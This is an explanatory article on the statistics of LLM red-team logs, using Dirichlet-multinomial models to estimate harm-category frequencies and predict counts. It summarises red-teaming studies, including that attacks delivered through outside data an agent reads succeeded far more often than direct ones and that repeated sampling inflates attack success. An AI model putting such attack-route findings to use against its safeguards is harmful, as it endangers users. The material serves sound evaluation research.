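# Estimating harm-category frequencies from red-team logs: the Dirichlet-multinomial model and adaptive attackers

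## What a red-team log records and which frequencies it can give

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out which harmful outputs it can produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The evaluators may be subject experts, crowdworkers, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. Their work produces a log of what they tried and how the target model responded.

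People who read red-team logs usually want to know frequencies, such as how often the tested model helps with fraud and how many more cases another thousand attempts would find. The Dirichlet-multinomial model is a standard way to estimate them. It treats each attempt as a roll of a loaded die whose faces are the possible outcomes. It starts with a rough guess of each outcome's probability and updates that guess with the logged counts. The model assumes that the result of one roll doesn't change how the die is loaded for the next. This assumption can fail with red-team logs, because an attacker whose request was just refused may well try something different.

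An *attempt* is one logged try at getting a harmful output from the target model. A *session* is a run of attempts by one attacker, who can learn from the earlier ones. Each attempt receives a single label, called its *outcome*, which is either "no harmful output" or one *harm category* such as fraud or hate. "No harmful output" covers both *refusals*, where the model declines the request, and harmless answers.

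Practitioners choose their harm categories in different ways. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one fixed 22 categories before the red teaming began, another used the 14 categories of an existing dataset, and a third sorted the interactions into six types of risk afterwards. The same conversations could therefore yield three different sets of frequencies.

### A real log from 2022

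In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published a log of 38,961 attempts that 324 US crowdworkers made for the AI company Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. The workers targeted language models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, some with safety training and some without. These models are long obsolete, but the log is still worth knowing in detail because few others come with such a full account of how the numbers were produced.

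Each attempt was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two candidate responses and chose the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to get a harmful response. At the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and by these self-ratings about 35% of attempts succeeded. Each paid task was a session of five attempts, typically on five different topics. Workers could then take on further tasks.

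About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned a fixed sum per task, which rewards speed, and some reused fill-in templates that produced long runs of nearly identical attempts. In addition, 17,739 attempts, or 46% of the log, targeted a single model because the researchers wanted those conversations as training data. An overall frequency from this log therefore mostly describes the results of a few dozen prolific people, with one model heavily over-represented.

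Reviewers added the harm categories later, and only to a sample of 1,000 transcripts, 500 from each of two 52-billion-parameter models. They tagged the kind of harm each attack was meant to elicit. Three reviewers read each transcript, and each could give it up to 2 of 20 tags, so one attempt could receive up to six. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying. "Other" was also common, and Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that no fixed list is likely to be complete. The raters disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

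Readers can group the attempts by attacker because each published record includes an anonymous worker number. But the datasheet lists no time stamp or task number, so readers cannot put the attempts in order to see what an attacker did after a refusal.

### Three frequencies of the same harm

This example uses an invented log of 20 sessions with 10 attempts each. The attackers choose their own targets. Each attempt aims at exactly one of five harm categories and gets one correct label. Of the 200 attempts, 40 produce harmful output.

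| Harm category | Attempts aimed at it | Harmful outputs | Attempt mix π | Success rate s | Outcome probability θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Fraud | 50 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Violence | 30 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Self-harm | 20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"The frequency of hate" could mean any of the last three columns. The *attempt mix* $\pi_c$ is the share of attempts aimed at category $c$, whether or not they succeed; for hate it is 60/200. The *category success rate* $s_c$ is the share of those attempts that produce harmful output in the category, here 18/60. The *outcome probability* $\theta_c$ is the chance that an attempt, taken at random from the whole exercise, ends in harm $c$, and the log's estimate of it is 18/200. (All the table's figures are estimates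 in this sense. The true values are unknown.)

If an attempt aimed at $c$ can only produce harm $c$, the three are tied together by

$$\theta_c = \pi_c\, s_c, \qquad \theta_0 = 1 - \sum_c \pi_c\, s_c,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the probability of no harmful output, estimated here at 0.80. The condition is a real restriction. An attempt at fraud can spill private data, and then $\theta_{\text{privacy}}$ needs an extra term for each category from which such spills come.

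A log that records only outcomes gives only θ. A θ of 0.04 for privacy could mean that attackers aimed 20% of their attempts at privacy and succeeded in 20% of those, or that they aimed 4% at privacy and succeeded every time. These two models would pose very different risks in deployment, and we can tell them apart only if the log also records the category each attempt targeted.

### Whose frequency is it?

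θ depends on what attackers attempt as well as on the target model. If the model in the invented log keeps its five success rates but the attackers' interests are reversed, 20 attempts go to hate, 30 to fraud, 40 to privacy, 50 to violence and 60 to self-harm. The expected θ for hate then falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and privacy, formerly third, becomes the most frequent harm at 0.04. The total falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. A reader who treated θ as a safety score would wrongly conclude that the developer had made the model safer.

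The success rate $s$ reflects the model more closely because it removes the effect of the attackers' choice of category, but it still depends on more than the model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 simulated attacks with one attacker model against five targets and varied only the instructions that the attacker received. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The examples may not explain the whole gap, because their presence depended on which of five source documents the instructions came from, and the documents differed in other ways. The researchers did assign the risk domain themselves. In their statistical model, a typical change of domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model, which multiplied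 them by 1.31.

Within a category, the success rate also depends on the route of the attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 tool-using models acting as agents. Attempts to make an agent take a forbidden action succeeded 4.2% of the time when the attacker addressed the agent directly and 36.8% of the time when the attack came through outside data that the agent read. The published rate for the category is 15.9%, but it could have been almost anywhere between those two figures if more attackers had used one route or the other, even with the same models.

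Comparing $s$ across categories is also difficult because nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests between them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. In the invented log, 30% of attacks succeed for hate and 7% for violence. The model might guard better against violence, or the attackers might have made easier requests about hate. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison meaningful if the requests in each category follow the distribution found in real use of the deployed system. The difference then describes what happens in practice, though still not an absolute weakness of the model. Red teams' requests rarely follow that distribution, and by design their members don't behave like ordinary users.

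### What counts as one try

Even with attackers, requests and target all held fixed, "attack success rate" can name different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, in the way that a survey result estimates something about a population, and ask what it estimates. Their answer has three parts: the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, the criteria for success, and the conditions of the exercise. Repeated sampling changes the quantity because it changes what has to happen for a goal to count as achieved. A "one-shot" rate asks how often a single response is harmful. A "top-1 of $K$" rate asks how often at least one of $K$ responses is. If one response is harmful with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the second quantity is

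$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is 0.98. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which the supposedly better method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other scored 31% with one. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, left them unaltered, and sampled 50 responses to each from one of the models that had looked safest in that study. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for single responses from that model, but it used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The gap is still very large for a procedure that uses no attack technique.

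The average single-attempt success probability $p$ doesn't in general determine the rate of at least one success in several attempts, because that rate also depends on how $p$ varies across requests. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the attacker gets ten tries. If every request has $p = 0.2$, at least one try succeeds for 89% of requests. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure is 20%. In the experiments on real models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 across most of the sampling settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as fewer requests had a success probability of practically zero. For the same reason, the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N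 Sampling*, give a case where one method trailed another on single attempts but had overtaken it by 15 attempts per request.

A log's success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. The invented log has a success rate of 20% per attempt. Its 40 harmful outputs could all fall in 4 of its 20 sessions, which would make 20% of sessions successful, or they could be spread over all 20, which would make it 100%. We can't tell which from the counts alone. In the agent competition, about 1.8 million attempts produced over 62,000 successes, or 3.4% per attempt, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives 12.7% in its headline table because it divides by user sessions. Both figures are legitimate, and either could be reported as "the attack success rate".

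Red teams still have good reason to make repeated attempts, because real attackers try again, and the US standards agency NIST has suggested that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. But any report of a result has to include the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded each attack result with its target model, its judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed, where those details were available.

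### The multinomial model

When each attempt is counted once and given one label, the invented log reduces to six counts: $x_0 = 160$ attempts with no harmful output, and 18, 12, 8, 2 and 0 harmful outputs in the five categories. The multinomial model gives the probability of such counts for any θ.

Three attempts are enough to see how it works. The chance that the first produces hate and the next two produce nothing harmful is $\theta_{\text{hate}}\,\theta_0^2$. The hateful output could equally have come second or third, so the probability of "one hate, two nothing" in any order is $3\,\theta_{\text{hate}}\,\theta_0^2$, or about 0.17 with the estimates above. For $n$ attempts and $k$ harm categories the same reasoning gives

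$$P(x_0, \dots, x_k \mid \theta) = \frac{n!}{x_0!\,x_1!\cdots x_k!}\;\theta_0^{x_0}\,\theta_1^{x_1}\cdots\theta_k^{x_k}.$$

The fraction counts the possible orders, and the product of powers is the probability of any one of them. Any exact set of counts is improbable, even when the model is right. Levine, in lecture notes on statistics, calculates a probability of 0.0004 that a fair die rolled 30 times shows each face exactly five times. The counts in the invented log have a probability of about 0.00045 when θ equals the observed shares, and a lower probability at any other value of θ.

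The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The number of attempts is fixed beforehand. A team that stops as soon as it has found enough harmful outputs breaks this.
- Each attempt gets exactly one label from the list. The transcripts with up to six tags don't qualify as they stand.
- The outcome probabilities stay the same from the first attempt to the last, so nobody updates the target or rewrites the instructions halfway through.
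- Once θ is known, earlier attempts say nothing more about the next one. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*.

An *adaptive attacker*, whose next attempt depends on how earlier attempts went, puts the last two in doubt together.

The third assumption allows attempts to have different aims, provided that the aims arise at random with the probabilities π, but it excludes quotas. If the organisers had ordered exactly 60 attempts at hate, the number of successes would follow a binomial distribution (the two-outcome case of the multinomial) with $n = 60$ and $p = 0.30$, and its standard deviation would be about 3.5. Under the multinomial model with $n = 200$ and $\theta = 0.09$, the standard deviation is about 4.0, because the number of attempts at hate also varies. An analyst who doesn't know whether there was a quota may get the error bars slightly wrong even if every count is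 correct.

When the assumptions hold, the natural estimate of $\theta_c$ is the observed share $x_c/n$, with standard error $\sqrt{\theta_c(1-\theta_c)/n}$. For hate, the estimate is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.02, which is respectable for 200 attempts. For self-harm, both the estimate and its standard error are 0, which nobody should believe. If one in ten self-harm attempts succeeded in the long run, twenty in a row would still fail with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. An estimate that allows for harms not yet observed needs a starting assumption in addition to the counts.

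## The Dirichlet prior and how the log updates it

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that describes what the analyst believes before reading the log. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the counts to give a *posterior*, the distribution that describes what the analyst should believe afterwards. The usual prior for multinomial counts is the Dirichlet distribution, mainly because the update then requires only addition.

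### The distribution and the update

Let $K$ be the number of outcomes, which is six in the invented log (five harms and "no harmful output"). A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each outcome, and its density is

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\Gamma(A)}{\prod_i \Gamma(\alpha_i)}\;\prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha_i - 1}, \qquad A = \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

over all sets of positive $\theta_i$ that sum to 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The factor in front makes the total probability equal 1, and the product determines the shape. The mean and variance of each outcome probability are

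$$E[\theta_i] = m_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{A}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\theta_i] = \frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{A+1}.$$

The proportions among the $\alpha_i$ set the mean of the distribution, and $A$ sets how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The density is flat when every $\alpha_i$ is 1 and concentrates near the edges, where some outcomes have probabilities close to zero, when every $\alpha_i$ is below 1.

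To update, multiply the prior by the probability of the observed counts. As a function of θ, the multinomial formula is a constant times $\prod_i \theta_i^{x_i}$, so

$$p(\theta \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha_i - 1} \times \prod_i \theta_i^{x_i} \;=\; \prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha_i + x_i - 1}.$$

The right-hand side is proportional to a Dirichlet density with parameters $\alpha_i + x_i$, so the posterior is Dir(α + x). The Dirichlet prior is *conjugate* to the multinomial, meaning that the posterior is also a Dirichlet. Each attempt adds 1 to the parameter of its outcome, so updating after every session gives the same posterior as updating once on the whole log.

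This explains why people call the $\alpha_i$ *pseudo-counts*: they enter the posterior exactly as attempts already seen would. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{x_i + \alpha_i}{n + A} = \frac{n}{n+A}\cdot\frac{x_i}{n} + \frac{A}{n+A}\cdot\frac{\alpha_i}{A},$$

a weighted average of the observed share and the prior mean. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005), in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*, note that such estimates are slightly biased but usually have a smaller total squared error than the raw shares. They also point out an exception. If the true probability of an outcome is 0, the raw share is always exactly right and nothing can beat it. The trouble with self-harm in the invented log is that nobody knows whether this is such a case.

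Two further properties make the Dirichlet easy to work with. First, if we merge outcomes, such as hate and violence, the result is still a Dirichlet, and the merged category's parameter is the sum of the original parameters. Second, merging everything except outcome $i$ leaves two outcomes, and a two-outcome Dirichlet is the *Beta distribution*. Each $\theta_i$ on its own therefore has a Beta$(\alpha_i,\, A - \alpha_i)$ distribution, and spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute its percentiles.

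### The 200-attempt log

With $\alpha_i = 1/2$ for each of the six outcomes, $A$ is 3 and the posterior parameters sum to 203. The intervals below run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of each Beta distribution.

| Outcome | Count | Posterior parameter | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful output | 160 | 160.5 | 79.1% | 73.2–84.4% |
| Hate | 18 | 18.5 | 9.1% | 5.6–13.4% |
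| Fraud | 12 | 12.5 | 6.2% | 3.3–9.8% |
| Privacy | 8 | 8.5 | 4.2% | 1.9–7.3% |
| Violence | 2 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.2–3.1% |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Any harm (merged) | 40 | 42.5 | 20.9% | 15.6–26.8% |

The posterior mean for fraud is 12.5/203, or about 6.2%. If the model and the prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true outcome probability for fraud lies between 3.3% and 9.8%. The posterior also gives a usable upper limit for self-harm, which the raw share could not.

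The 1.2% limit applies to θ, not to the category success rate $s$, which is estimated from only the 20 attempts aimed at self-harm, a tenth of the total. With half a pseudo-count each for success and failure, the posterior for $s$ is Beta(0.5, 20.5), and its 95% interval runs up to about 12%.

Two harms can differ in frequency even if their intervals overlap. The intervals for privacy and violence overlap between 1.9% and 3.1%, but privacy's share of the two combined has a Beta(8.5, 2.5) distribution, which gives a 97% probability that privacy is more frequent.

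### How many pseudo-counts?

The analyst has to choose the 1/2. Three choices are common when there is no earlier data, and all three treat every outcome alike. Their estimates differ most for the harm that does not appear in the log.

| Prior | α per outcome | A | Fraud, mean | Self-harm, mean | Self-harm, upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 6 | 6.3% | 0.49% | 1.8% |
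| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 3 | 6.2% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Perks | 1/K = 1/6 | 1 | 6.1% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Laplace used the uniform prior for two outcomes in 1774, and De Morgan extended the resulting estimate to several in 1847. The argument for this prior is that no value of θ should be favored in advance. R. A. Fisher objected that a prior that is flat for a probability is not flat for its logarithm, so whether a prior favors some values depends on the scale. Harold Jeffreys derived his prior from a rule that avoids this objection because it gives equivalent answers on any scale. For the multinomial, the rule gives 1/2 per outcome.

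The Jeffreys and uniform priors both have more weight relative to the data as the list of outcomes gets longer. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give an example with 1,000 cells and only three observations, two in one cell and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half a count to every cell, including the 998 empty ones, so the two cells that contain all the data receive a combined posterior probability of 4/503, or 0.8%. The uniform prior gives them even less. With $\alpha = 1/K$, which Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947, the whole prior has the weight of one observation, and the two cells get about 50% and 25%.

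Berger and colleagues also give a more systematic argument. When a single category is of interest, their theory recommends the posterior Beta$(x_i + 1/2,\; n - x_i + 1/2)$. No single Dirichlet prior gives that result for every category, so they searched for the common α that comes closest on average. For tables of 10 to 1,000 cells, the best value was about $0.8/K$, which they round to $1/K$. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) expresses disappointment at how little the paper's methods resemble the underlying theory, but calls this method the most promising. As an alternative, Berger and colleagues put a prior on α itself and let the counts help determine it.

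Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that the $1/K$ prior is inadequate when some counts are zero and that there is no need to depart from the uniform prior. The self-harm row, which has a count of zero, shows the problem. Under the $1/K$ prior its interval stops at 0.7%, yet if the true rate were 0.7%, about a quarter of all 200-attempt logs would contain no self-harm output. The log is therefore weak evidence against such a rate, and the low limit must come mostly from the prior. The uniform prior's limit is 1.8%, and at that rate only about 3% of logs would contain no self-harm output.

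The choice of prior barely matters for the common harms in this log. For a harm with no observed cases, it changes the upper limit on the frequency by a factor of more than two. The limit always falls as α shrinks, which makes the harm look rarer. A team that reports such a limit should name the prior next to it, and the uniform prior is the safer default as long as the list of outcomes is short.

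### A range of priors

Walley (1996) objected to all three choices on more basic grounds. Suppose someone draws coloured marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it contains. The estimate for red should not depend on whether the other marbles count as one category or as ten, but with the priors above it does. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, shows that under the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, an analyst can push the estimate as close to 0 or 1 as desired by splitting the categories finely enough. Harm categories are about as arbitrary as colours, since one team may use a single "fraud" category where another uses four categories for different kinds of scam.

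Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes only the total number of pseudo-counts, $s_0$, and uses every possible way of dividing them among the outcomes. (The literature writes $s$ for this total, a letter that already stands for the success rate here.) The posterior mean then becomes a range,

$$\frac{x_i}{n + s_0} \;\le\; E[\theta_i \mid x] \;\le\; \frac{x_i + s_0}{n + s_0},$$

whose ends come from giving outcome $i$ none or all of the pseudo-counts. $K$ no longer appears. Before any data the range runs from 0 to 1, as it should for someone who knows nothing. In Walley's example one marble in six is red, and with $s_0 = 2$ the range for the next marble is 0.125 to 0.375.

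The usual values of $s_0$ are 1 and 2. With $s_0 = 2$, estimates from the invented log range from 5.9% to 6.9% for fraud and from 0 to 1.0% for self-harm. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior. With sampling error included, the 95% interval for self-harm reaches 2.7% in the most pessimistic case, where both pseudo-counts are assigned to self-harm.

The value of $s_0$ is still a matter of judgement, and it controls how fast the range narrows. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a paper on machines whose components fail together, concludes that the model with $s_0 = 2$ updates too fast when counts are zero. With this value, the upper estimate falls from 100% to 9% after 20 attempts without a case. That may be too fast for a severe harm that attackers have barely tried to elicit.

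### What equal pseudo-counts assume about total harm

A prior that treats all six outcomes alike favors harm, because five of them are harms. By the merging rule, the prior for total harm with $\alpha = 1/2$ is Beta(2.5, 0.5), whose mean is 5/6. Before the first attempt, this prior gives only an 8% probability that the target model produces harmful output in fewer than half of attempts. With 20 harm categories, the prior mean would be 20/21, or 95%.

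Two hundred attempts remove most of this effect. The estimate for total harm is 20.9% with five categories, and sorting the same 40 harmful outputs into 20 categories would raise it to 23.8%. A small log can give absurd estimates. After ten attempts with no harmful output, the estimated harm rate is 19% with five categories and 49% with twenty. With five categories, the $1/K$ prior has the same mean of 5/6 for total harm but carries less weight, so its estimate after ten clean attempts is 8%.

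The repair is to ask two questions separately: does an attempt succeed, and if so, which harm results? Let $h$ be the total probability of harm and $q_c$ the share of harmful outputs that fall in category $c$, so that $\theta_c = h\,q_c$ and $\theta_0 = 1 - h$. The probability of the counts then splits into two factors,

$$\theta_0^{160}\prod_c \theta_c^{x_c} \;=\; (1-h)^{160}\,h^{40} \;\times\; \prod_c q_c^{x_c}.$$

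If $h$ has a Beta prior and $q$ a separate Dirichlet prior, each is updated by its own factor of the likelihood. With Beta(1/2, 1/2) for $h$ and 1/2 per category for $q$, the posterior for $h$ is Beta(40.5, 160.5), with a mean of 20.1% and a 95% interval of 14.9% to 26.0%, however many categories there are. Fraud's share of the harmful outputs is 12.5/42.5, or 29%, and multiplying this by the mean of $h$ gives fraud an outcome probability of 5.9%. Under these priors, ten clean attempts give a harm rate of 4.5%.

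This *nested* prior generalises the ordinary one. Bernard presents a theorem that in any Dirichlet distribution, the total for a group of outcomes is independent of the shares within the group, and both have Dirichlet distributions. The plain prior with $\alpha = 1/2$ is therefore the nested prior with Beta(2.5, 0.5) for $h$. The repair replaces only that Beta distribution, with one an analyst might believe. Beta(1/2, 1/2) still has a mean of 50%, and a team with logs from similar models could reasonably choose a prior with a lower mean.

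### Harms that rise together

A model with weak safety training is likely to produce more hate and more violence. A Dirichlet prior cannot represent this belief, because the covariance between any two outcome probabilities is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\theta_i, \theta_j] = -\frac{\alpha_i\,\alpha_j}{A^2(A+1)},$$

which is negative for every choice of α. The probabilities sum to 1, and in a Dirichlet distribution any increase in one comes on average at the expense of all the others.

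Oddly, under the plain prior with $\alpha = 1/2$, a hateful output and a refusal lower the estimate for violence by the same amount. The estimate starts at 1/6, or 16.7%, and drops to 0.5/4, or 12.5%, whether the first attempt produces hate or a refusal.

The nested prior does better here too. Categories in a group are positively correlated when their parameters add up to more than the group's parameter (Turner, Luedeker and McGee, 2024, *Analysis of Compositional Data with Positive Correlations among Components*). The nested prior above meets this condition, since the five harms' parameters add up to 2.5 and the group's parameter is 1/2. The estimate for violence starts at 10%. A hateful output raises it to 10.7%, while a refusal would instead lower it to 5%.

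But all the harms in one group still rise and fall together in the same way. An analyst who expects hate to go with violence but not with privacy needs either more levels of nesting or a different distribution. The standard alternative is the *logistic-normal*. It draws numbers $X_1, \dots, X_K$ from a multivariate normal distribution, which can have any pattern of correlations, and turns them into probabilities:

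$$\theta_i = \frac{e^{X_i}}{\sum_j e^{X_j}}.$$

The logistic-normal posterior has no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate it. The prior also has more parameters. For six outcomes, the Dirichlet needs six, whereas the logistic-normal needs five means and fifteen variances and covariances (one of the six $X$s can stay fixed, since only differences matter). An analyst can't estimate these from a single log, because it gives only one observation of one model's harm frequencies. To learn which harms rise together, the analyst needs logs from many models or many attackers.

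### "Don't Pass@k": the same update for graded outputs

Evaluators of language models have begun to use the Dirichlet update for outputs with more than two grades. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, offer it as a replacement for Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. A model answers each of $M$ questions $N$ times, and each answer receives one of $G$ grades. Every question gets its own Dirichlet distribution with one pseudo-count per grade. If $n_{qg}$ answers to question $q$ received grade $g$, and the evaluator values that grade at $w_g$, the model's score is

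$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{g} w_g\,\frac{n_{qg} + 1}{N + G}.$$

The Dirichlet variances and covariances give the standard deviation of the score exactly, even for small $N$. Hariri and colleagues rank neighbouring models as tied when their scores differ by less than 1.645 standard deviations of the difference.

They tried the method first on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins with known probabilities, and then on 20 real models that answered questions from four mathematics competitions 80 times each. Among 11 of the real models, the ranking settled into its final order after an average of 44 trials on one competition, compared with about 70 for the best version of Pass@k. On another, it took 27 trials, compared with about 49. On a third, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 trials. Rankings take longer to settle when models have similar success rates. In the simulations,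 separating two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% at 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question.

The Bayesian method's advantage over Pass@k is less impressive than these numbers make it look. The "final order" for the real models is the Bayesian method's own ranking after 80 trials, which favours that method, although it also won in the simulations, where the truth was known. Hariri and colleagues also prove that with a uniform prior, their ranking is identical to the ranking by plain average score. The faster convergence therefore comes from averaging, and the Dirichlet contributes the error bars. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so an average score can't replace it.

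The graded version is more useful for red teaming. Hariri and colleagues scored the mathematics answers under several rubrics that combined correctness with format, length or confidence. The best model stayed first under all the selected rubrics, but models in the middle changed places, for instance when a rubric penalised confident mistakes. A red team could grade outputs as refusal, partial help or full help, assign each grade a weight, and use the same formula to get an average severity with an error bar. The ranking of target models might depend on those weights, so they belong in the published result.

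In another simulation, they ranked updated versions of eight simulated models, using trials of the old versions as pseudo-counts in the prior. This helped when there were few new trials. But with 16 old trials per question, the ranking eventually became worse than it would have been with a uniform prior, because the old trials kept pulling the estimates towards the old versions. Red teams that carry over the log of a previous release face the same risk, and can reduce it by counting each old attempt as a fraction of a new one.

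Hariri and colleagues caution that their error bars cover only the randomness of a finite sample, not errors from biased questions or badly designed rubrics. They also assume in their experiments that the trials are independent, which is reasonable for a model that answers the same question 80 times from scratch, but not for an adaptive attacker.

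## Predicting the counts in further attempts

A team with 200 logged attempts may want to predict the outcome counts in the next 100. The *posterior predictive distribution* gives the probability of these counts by averaging their multinomial probability over all possible values of θ, weighting each value by its posterior density. This accounts for uncertainty in the estimated outcome probabilities. Putting the estimates directly into the multinomial formula gives sensible averages but too narrow a range, because it treats the estimates as exact.

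The posterior parameters are $\alpha'_i = \alpha_i + x_i$, and their total is $A' = A + n$. With a prior of half a pseudo-count per outcome, the invented log gives $A' = 203$ and a fraud parameter of 12.5.

### The next attempt, and the one after

If we knew θ, the probability that the next attempt produces harm $k$ would simply be $\theta_k$. Since we don't, we average $\theta_k$ over the posterior, which gives the posterior mean:

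$$P(\text{next} = k \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_k + x_k}{A + n}.$$

For fraud this is 12.5/203, or 6.2%. With two outcomes and one pseudo-count each, the formula becomes $(x+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's *rule of succession*.

To predict two attempts, apply the rule once, add the predicted outcome to the counts, and apply it again. The probability that the next two attempts both produce fraud is

$$\frac{12.5}{203} \times \frac{13.5}{204} \approx 0.41\%,$$

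slightly more than the 0.38% that comes from squaring the first factor. The second factor is larger because another case of fraud would be evidence that fraud is more common than the log suggested. Nothing about the target model has changed between the two attempts, only our knowledge of it. (The same arithmetic describes a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of its colour.)

We can continue like this for $m$ attempts. If $y_i$ of them end in outcome $i$, the numerators for that outcome are $\alpha'_i, \alpha'_i + 1, \ldots, \alpha'_i + y_i - 1$. The denominators run from $A'$ to $A' + m - 1$. Changing the order of the outcomes only rearranges the numerators, so every order has the same probability. Multiplying that probability by the number of orders gives the probability of the counts.

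### The same result by averaging over θ

Tu, in *The Dirichlet-Multinomial and Dirichlet-Categorical models for Bayesian inference*, does the averaging in one step:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int \frac{m!}{\prod_i y_i!}\prod_i \theta_i^{y_i} \;\times\; \frac{\Gamma(A')}{\prod_i\Gamma(\alpha'_i)}\prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha'_i - 1}\, d\theta.$$

The powers of θ combine into $\prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha'_i + y_i - 1}$, which is a Dirichlet density without its constant. We know that constant, so we know the integral: it is $\prod_i \Gamma(\alpha'_i + y_i)\,/\,\Gamma(A' + m)$. Therefore

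$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{m!}{\prod_i y_i!}\;\frac{\Gamma(A')}{\Gamma(A'+m)}\;\prod_i \frac{\Gamma(\alpha'_i + y_i)}{\Gamma(\alpha'_i)}.$$

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. It agrees with the attempt-by-attempt method because $\Gamma(a+y)/\Gamma(a)$ is just $a(a+1)\cdots(a+y-1)$.

### Why the range is wider

With $p_i = \alpha'_i/A'$, the mean, variance and covariance of the future counts are

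$$E[Y_i] = m\,p_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[Y_i] = m\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\frac{m+A'}{1+A'}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[Y_i, Y_j] = -m\,p_i\,p_j\,\frac{m+A'}{1+A'}.$$

Without the last factor, these are the multinomial formulas with θ fixed at its estimate. The factor appears because the variance is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance variation in the count for a given θ, which averages $m\,p_i(1-p_i)\,A'/(A'+1)$ over the posterior. The second is the variance of the expected count $m\theta_i$ due to uncertainty about θ, which is $m^2\,p_i(1-p_i)/(A'+1)$.

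For the number of fraud cases in 100 further attempts, chance contributes 5.75 to the variance and uncertainty about θ contributes 2.83. The total variance is 8.58, so the standard deviation is 2.9, compared with 2.4 from chance alone.

| Outcome | Expected count in 100 | SD, θ treated as known | SD, predictive | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful output | 79.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | over 99.9% |
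| Hate | 9.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | over 99.9% |
| Fraud | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 99% |
| Privacy | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 97% |
| Violence | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Any harm (merged) | 20.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | over 99.9% |

The difference matters in the tails, although it looks small. The 95% range for fraud is 1 to 13 cases, compared with 2 to 11 when θ is fixed. The probability of 13 or more cases is 2.7% instead of 0.9%, so an analyst who fixed θ and treated such a count as a sign that the model had worsened would raise false alarms three times as often as they expected. Averaging over θ also makes low counts more likely. For violence, it reduces the chance of at least one case from 71% to 64%.

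Under the model, total harm has a standard deviation of 5.0. Adding the five harms' variances as though the counts were independent gives 5.4, which is too high because the covariances are all negative.

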